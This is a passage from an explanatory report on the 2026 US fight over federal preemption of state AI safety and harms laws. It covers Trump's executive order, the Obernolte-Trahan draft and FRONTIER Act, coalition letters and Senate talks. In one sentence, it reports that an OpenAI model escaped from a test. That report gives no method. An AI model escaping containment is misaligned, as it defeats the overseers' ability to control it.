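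- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models change "truthful outputs".

The order threatened both camps, but it threatened harms groups more explicitly. Trump named only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, and claimed it might force models to give false results. But he also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Officials could try to use that clause against SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. A federal disclosure standard could also replace those laws, though some safety groups might welcome one that was strong enough.

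Child-safety groups got better terms in the law that Trump told his advisers to draft, which would preempt conflicting state AI laws but not those on child safety, data centers or state governments' own use of AI. Like Blackburn's compromise, it exempted child safety but not discrimination or catastrophic risk. The exemption applied only to the proposed law, so it did not bar the task force from suing over a child-safety law, although the White House said it wouldn't target laws that protect children.

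The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026. In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law. This was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, accused the state of forcing "woke DEI ideology" on AI companies. The department didn't say whether it intervened as part of its work under the order.

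The administration was slower to carry out its threats about funding. The Commerce Department's list was due by March 11. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that at the end of September, states were still waiting for guidance on how they could use all of their broadband money. But the threats could influence states before anyone carried them out. Louisiana halted several AI bills after the White House warned that they might cost the state broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*.

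Elsewhere, the order seems to have discouraged few legislators. States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans wrote some of them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Many of the new bills were narrower than earlier ones, especially on bias, where governors had blocked or weakened broad proposals before Trump's order. Trump's instruction to draft a federal law took the dispute back to Congress.

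## The 2026 dispute over trading state laws for federal safety rules

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had helped defeat it, proposed a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have put federal safety duties on frontier developers and, in return, stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Opponents of the moratorium could say that it took away state laws and gave nothing back. Now the groups that had united to defend state laws in general had to decide whether any federal offer was worth giving some of them up.

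### What the draft offered

Obernolte and Trahan published the draft for comment before introducing it, and two more members from each party joined them (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that she acted because of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities that Anthropic had announced in April. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) calls the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it".

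Most of the duties on developers, such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting critical incidents, came from SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The draft also went beyond the state laws:

- Every six months, licensed auditors would check each large developer. They would judge whether its precautions against catastrophe were adequate, as well as whether it had obeyed the law.
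- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI, would get $100 million a year and the power to license those auditors and write rules for them.
- The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks.

In exchange, states could not pass, keep or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer did before releasing a model, including choosing what to train it for, training it and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws that didn't single out AI and laws on how people used AI after its release.

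This was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which would also have blocked laws on the use of AI. For workers, the draft also required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor. But it had no federal rules on biased hiring software or on chatbots for children, so people who cared about those subjects depended on the state laws it left in place.

### Where development ends and use begins

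A Texas law known as TRAIGA forbids developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Bullock, who works at LawAI, thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden that ban, because legislators wrote it as a rule about development. Idaho's chatbot law is a harder case. It appears to regulate use, since it applies to companies that operate chatbots, but a judge might decide that it really regulates development if a company can comply only by retraining its chatbot.

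No existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating" to preempt state laws, so judges would have little to guide them. Bullock expects them to look at what a state law does, not just how legislators worded it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, and the Court reasoned that a state could otherwise get around this by banning the sale of any meat produced in a way it disliked. A company could use the same reasoning against a state that regulated the release of a chatbot to control how the company trained it.

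Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the five main safety groups, raised the same problem in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026). It argued that developers do the core safety work, such as fixing a biased or dangerous model. A state could therefore keep authority over an employer that used biased software but lose authority over the company best able to fix it.

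More than 130 organizations went further in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter of June 18. They wrote that companies can prevent dangerous behavior only by training it out of a model, and that companies could therefore recast almost any rule about AI behavior as a rule about development. That claim is too strong because companies also filter what a model produces, although the signers call filters a thin last line of defense. The draft also left in place general laws against discrimination in lending, which would still prohibit one of the signers' examples, an algorithm that denies loans because of race.

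Their argument about the cost of lawsuits doesn't depend on winning those points. A state attorney general with a small budget might decide not to enforce a chatbot law if enforcement meant years of litigation against some of the world's richest companies. As the signers put it, "Preemption does not have to win in court to win." They cited critics of AB 1064, a California bill on AI and children, who said companies would have to change how they trained their models. The source is a blog post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, not a company's legal brief. But if a specialist like Bullock can't predict which chatbot laws would survive, state officials have good reason to worry.

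### Why both camps rejected the draft

Some groups opposed the trade before they could read it. On May 21, after news reports about the negotiations, nearly 50 organizations asked Trahan to walk away and promise publicly not to support any AI bill that preempted state law. Encode and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) were among the signers of the letter, which Tech Oversight Project (2026) published. The groups wanted a federal baseline that left state laws in place. They objected to preemption itself, so stronger audits would not have resolved their objection.

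On the day the draft came out, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, he listed what it failed to address, including discrimination in housing and employment, consumer fraud, deepfakes and AI companions. He was right about the omissions, but they would do harm only if states could not fill them, so his argument depends on how broadly judges would read "development". Branch also complained that the draft relied on future federal frameworks that a divided Congress would probably never pass. That criticism was unfair when applied to the frontier provisions, because the draft itself would have created those duties, though federal officials would still have had to write the detailed rules.

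The signers of the June 18 letter acknowledged that the draft had worthwhile provisions and said Congress could pass them on their own "whenever it likes". But Congress had never passed a law of this kind, and Obernolte was offering these provisions because he wanted preemption. The signers suggested a more practical test at the end of the letter, writing that Congress shouldn't take away state laws until it offered "far stronger protections" in each area those laws covered. By that test the draft did fairly well on catastrophic risk but failed on chatbots and hiring software, where it offered almost nothing in return.

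Some safety groups opposed the draft even though they stood to gain stronger audits from it. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan, and the Alliance for Secure AI signed the June 18 letter. The Alliance's leader, Brendan Steinhauser, was polite about the sponsors' effort in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* but thought "the states should continue to lead on AI protections". If policy core beliefs had decided the matter, safety groups should have been readier to accept the draft than harms-focused groups were.

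Safety groups would also have lost SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 under the offer, along with the chance to improve on them, so it tested more than their loyalty to harms groups. Bullock considers losing the chance to improve on these laws the draft's biggest drawback. He expects AI to become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, and he expects states to respond in 2027, 2028 and 2029 with laws that would have been politically impossible in 2026. A three-year ban would cover most of that period.

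### The case for making a deal

Bullock opposed the draft as written, but he wanted its critics to help fix it. He thinks state governments lack the staff and legal powers to supervise frontier developers well. The Illinois law, for example, lets developers choose and pay their auditors, who could end up competing to be the least demanding. A federal agency could refuse to license lenient auditors. Bullock also points out that Elon Musk's company xAI satisfies SB 53 with a minimal safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department could have demanded one under the draft.

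He also argues that if Congress does nothing, the executive branch will improvise. On June 12, eight days after the draft came out, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from everyone. The administration may have had good reasons, but it used a law written for other purposes and gave the company no regular way to object. State laws can't solve this problem, which makes it one of the better arguments for a federal law.

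However, a federal regulator is useful only if it does its job, and Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been skeptical about AI safety. If Lutnick had written weak rules, states could not have added stronger ones for three years. The draft was also unclear about what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. It protected whistleblowers only when they reported a violation of federal law, which left the main gap in existing law open.

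Bullock would accept a one-to-one trade, in which federal rules on catastrophic risk replaced only state rules on catastrophic risk. He predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support it or at least stay neutral, and that other opponents, such as child-safety advocates, would probably do the same.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was more critical of the safety groups. In *The Flood*, he attributes their rejection of the draft to two decisions. The first was to defeat this offer and wait for a better one, because they believed time was on their side. The second was to join a very broad alliance against the moratorium. Most of its members, such as unions and child-safety groups, would never give up state laws for narrow rules on frontier safety. He warns that safety groups may end up acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

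Leicht objected especially to ARI's advertisements. By his account, they left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He worries that a politician who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with unions on other matters will see what happened to Trahan and stay quiet.

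ARI can fairly reply that it works on present harms as well as catastrophic ones, so it wasn't borrowing someone else's cause. The gamble on a better offer also succeeded when Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill seven weeks later, which Leicht himself called "actually worth going for". The effect on other politicians is harder to judge. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors for the new bill, the same six members who released the draft. That fits Leicht's fear that the campaign scared people away, but many bills have few sponsors for more ordinary reasons.

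He admits that the draft was probably never going to pass, and that perhaps no Democrat can win a majority against labor, child-safety groups and public opinion. He proposes funding a wider range of safety organizations, including some that would accept a deal like this one. Much of the money would come from employees of frontier developers who are about to become rich when their companies go public. That is unlikely to reassure critics on the harms side who already think the safety camp is too close to the industry.

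### The narrower bill of July

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, the same week Congress learned that an OpenAI model had escaped from a test. They dropped the sections on workers and education, kept the frontier rules and rewrote the preemption clause. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk or incident reporting. The summary says the clause was aimed at existing laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, despite the word "new". Rules on the use of AI, laws protecting minors and general laws would stand.

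The table compares how the two proposals would have affected some of the disputed state laws. The results for June mostly follow Bullock's analysis, and those for July follow from Trahan's summary, so a court could disagree with either.

| State law | What it covers | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Overridden for three years | Main duties overridden, with no end date |
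| Texas's TRAIGA | Developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, among other things | Almost certainly overridden in part | Probably kept |
| Colorado's SB 189 | Notices about automated decisions | Almost certainly overridden | Probably kept |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Safety rules for companies that operate chatbots | Uncertain | Probably kept |

The June draft would have overridden state laws that each camp had worked for, while most of its new federal protections would have gone to only one camp. The July bill mainly put at risk laws that safety groups had worked for, so harms-focused groups had much less to lose. Safety groups would also gain the most from the bill's federal rules.

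The new bill was also tougher on developers in one respect, because it would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order based on preliminary findings would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the company could challenge a final order in court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which directly addressed Bullock's worry about improvisation.

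His opinion changed accordingly. In *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, he called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted changes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had asked Trahan to abandon the talks in May, said the bill was "very much a step in the right direction" but that important issues remained. Trahan's office chose favorable comments, and none came from the seven main harms-focused groups.

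ARI was less satisfied. Its president, Brad Carson, pointed out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the federal system of auditors would take years to set up. Preemption would have expired after three years under the June draft, but it was permanent in this version. Carson also feared that loose drafting might let companies challenge state laws on patient and consumer safety. Better drafting could fix these problems, for example by keeping each state law in force until its federal replacement is ready. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, praised the bill and asked for that change.

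Carson's other, more basic objection was that the bill let developers judge their own models before release. It defined acceptable precautions as those that made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the government could intervene only if danger was imminent. People who don't trust companies to judge their own products would object to this even if the bill preempted no state laws. The bill also lacked whistleblower protections, which the June draft had at least tried to provide.

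### The Senate talks and the September letter

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third proposal, a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account from Senate aides and others close to the talks. The government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published its text, so it was unclear which ones. They were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

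In a September 16 letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), 20 organizations and five individuals listed what they would require from any such law. They wanted binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. The negotiators' reported plan seemed to partly meet the first demand, but overriding state laws would violate the third. No state frontier law met the first demand either, since SB 53 and its successors mostly require companies to publish and follow their own standards.

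The signers described "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Besides all five main safety groups, they included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge, which work mainly on consumer protection, democracy or open communications. In May 2025, Demand Progress had mentioned biological weapons in one sentence of a letter about present harms. In September 2026, its advocacy arm signed a letter mostly about catastrophe. That summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, and warnings from company insiders had made the subject easier to raise. The same day as the September letter, ten House members from both parties cited those events when they asked their leaders to act, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

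Safety groups also borrowed arguments from harms groups. On February 4, ARI and the conservative Institute for Family Studies had led a letter from 30 groups to the Senate (ARI, 2026). The groups compared preemption to Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, and argued that Congress shouldn't give AI companies a similar shield. ARI, Encode and FLI signed, although the letter was about surveillance at work, deepfakes and harm to children and didn't mention catastrophic risk.

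The table shows how the same twelve organizations compared for 2025 responded to the four letters of 2026.

| Organization | February 4 (ARI and Institute for Family Studies) | May 21 (Tech Oversight Project) | June 18 (Demand Progress) | September 16 (published by ARI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harms-focused** | | | | |
| ACLU | No | No | No | No |
| AI Now Institute | No | No | Yes | No |
| CDT | No | No | No | No |
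| DAIR | No | No | No | No |
| Data & Society | No | No | Yes | No |
| EPIC | No | No | No | No |
| Leadership Conference | No | No | No | No |
| **Safety-focused** | | | | |
| ARI | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Encode | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | No | No | No | Yes |
| Secure AI Project | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **3** | **2** | **2** | **5** |

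The harms groups in the table signed letters only twice in 2026, down from 16 times in 2025, while the safety groups signed 10 times, up from 6. No letter in 2026 had signers from both sets of groups.

The separation was less sharp than it looks from the twelve organizations. UnidosUS, the National Women's Law Center and the National Action Network, which all work on civil rights, signed the June letter along with the Alliance for Secure AI. Three organizations signed all four letters: Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project and the youth group Design It For Us. All three campaign for stricter rules on technology companies, and none specializes in catastrophic risk or discrimination.

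Part of the change is probably due to who organized the letters. The Leadership Conference led a letter in 2025 but none of these four, while ARI helped lead one of the four and published another. Another possible reason is that the September letter was about frontier models and did not mention discrimination, so a civil rights organization may have had no particular reason to sign it.

EPIC's row is empty because it signed none of the four letters, but it contested each of the administration's attempts to weaken state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", which EPIC called "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law overrides state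 laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. The ACLU, CDT, DAIR and the Leadership Conference had all opposed preemption in 2025, and there is no sign that any of them changed its position.

EPIC and its allies also had to defend state laws within the states. Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination in May, before any court had ruled on the suits by xAI and the Justice Department. The new law relies mainly on notices, and EPIC said legislators had removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Harms-focused groups thus lost much of their best-known state law even though Congress had not preempted it.

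### After the midterms

In October, progressive groups tried to turn the dispute into an election issue. Guardrails Action, which had signed the June letter, warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). It is unclear whether the threat changed any candidate's position. In November, Democrats, who had mostly opposed preemption, won the House, so they would decide which AI bills reached the House floor from January 2027.

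Trahan offered more on November 19, when she published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she called "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. This was close to what the May letter had asked of her and to the third demand of the September letter. But companies would gain little from the trade, because they wanted preemption so that they could follow one set of rules. Under a floor, they would still have to follow the federal rules and any stricter ones in California, New York or Illinois.

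The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, has claimed that Washington would save roughly $600 billion by the end of 2035 if Congress overrode the states' AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that the association expects if companies adopt AI faster. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and even if it were right, a floor would produce little of the saving. Republicans who accepted new duties on developers in exchange for a single national standard may therefore see less reason to vote for those duties. It is unclear whether Obernolte supports the change.

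Somebody would also have to decide which law is more protective. The July bill would have made developers report any theft of a model's weights, while SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and the June draft would have given them 15 days. If judges compared the laws clause by clause, the strictest version of each rule could survive. If they compared whole laws, a state might lose its stricter deadline because its law was weaker on something else. Companies would have an incentive to fight over the comparison in court, and the June signers had already raised this worry about lawsuits.

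As of late November, Trahan had not released the full text of her revision, and the House had not voted on the original bill. That bill will expire when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Any version will need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of the president, who has spent a year trying to override state AI laws.
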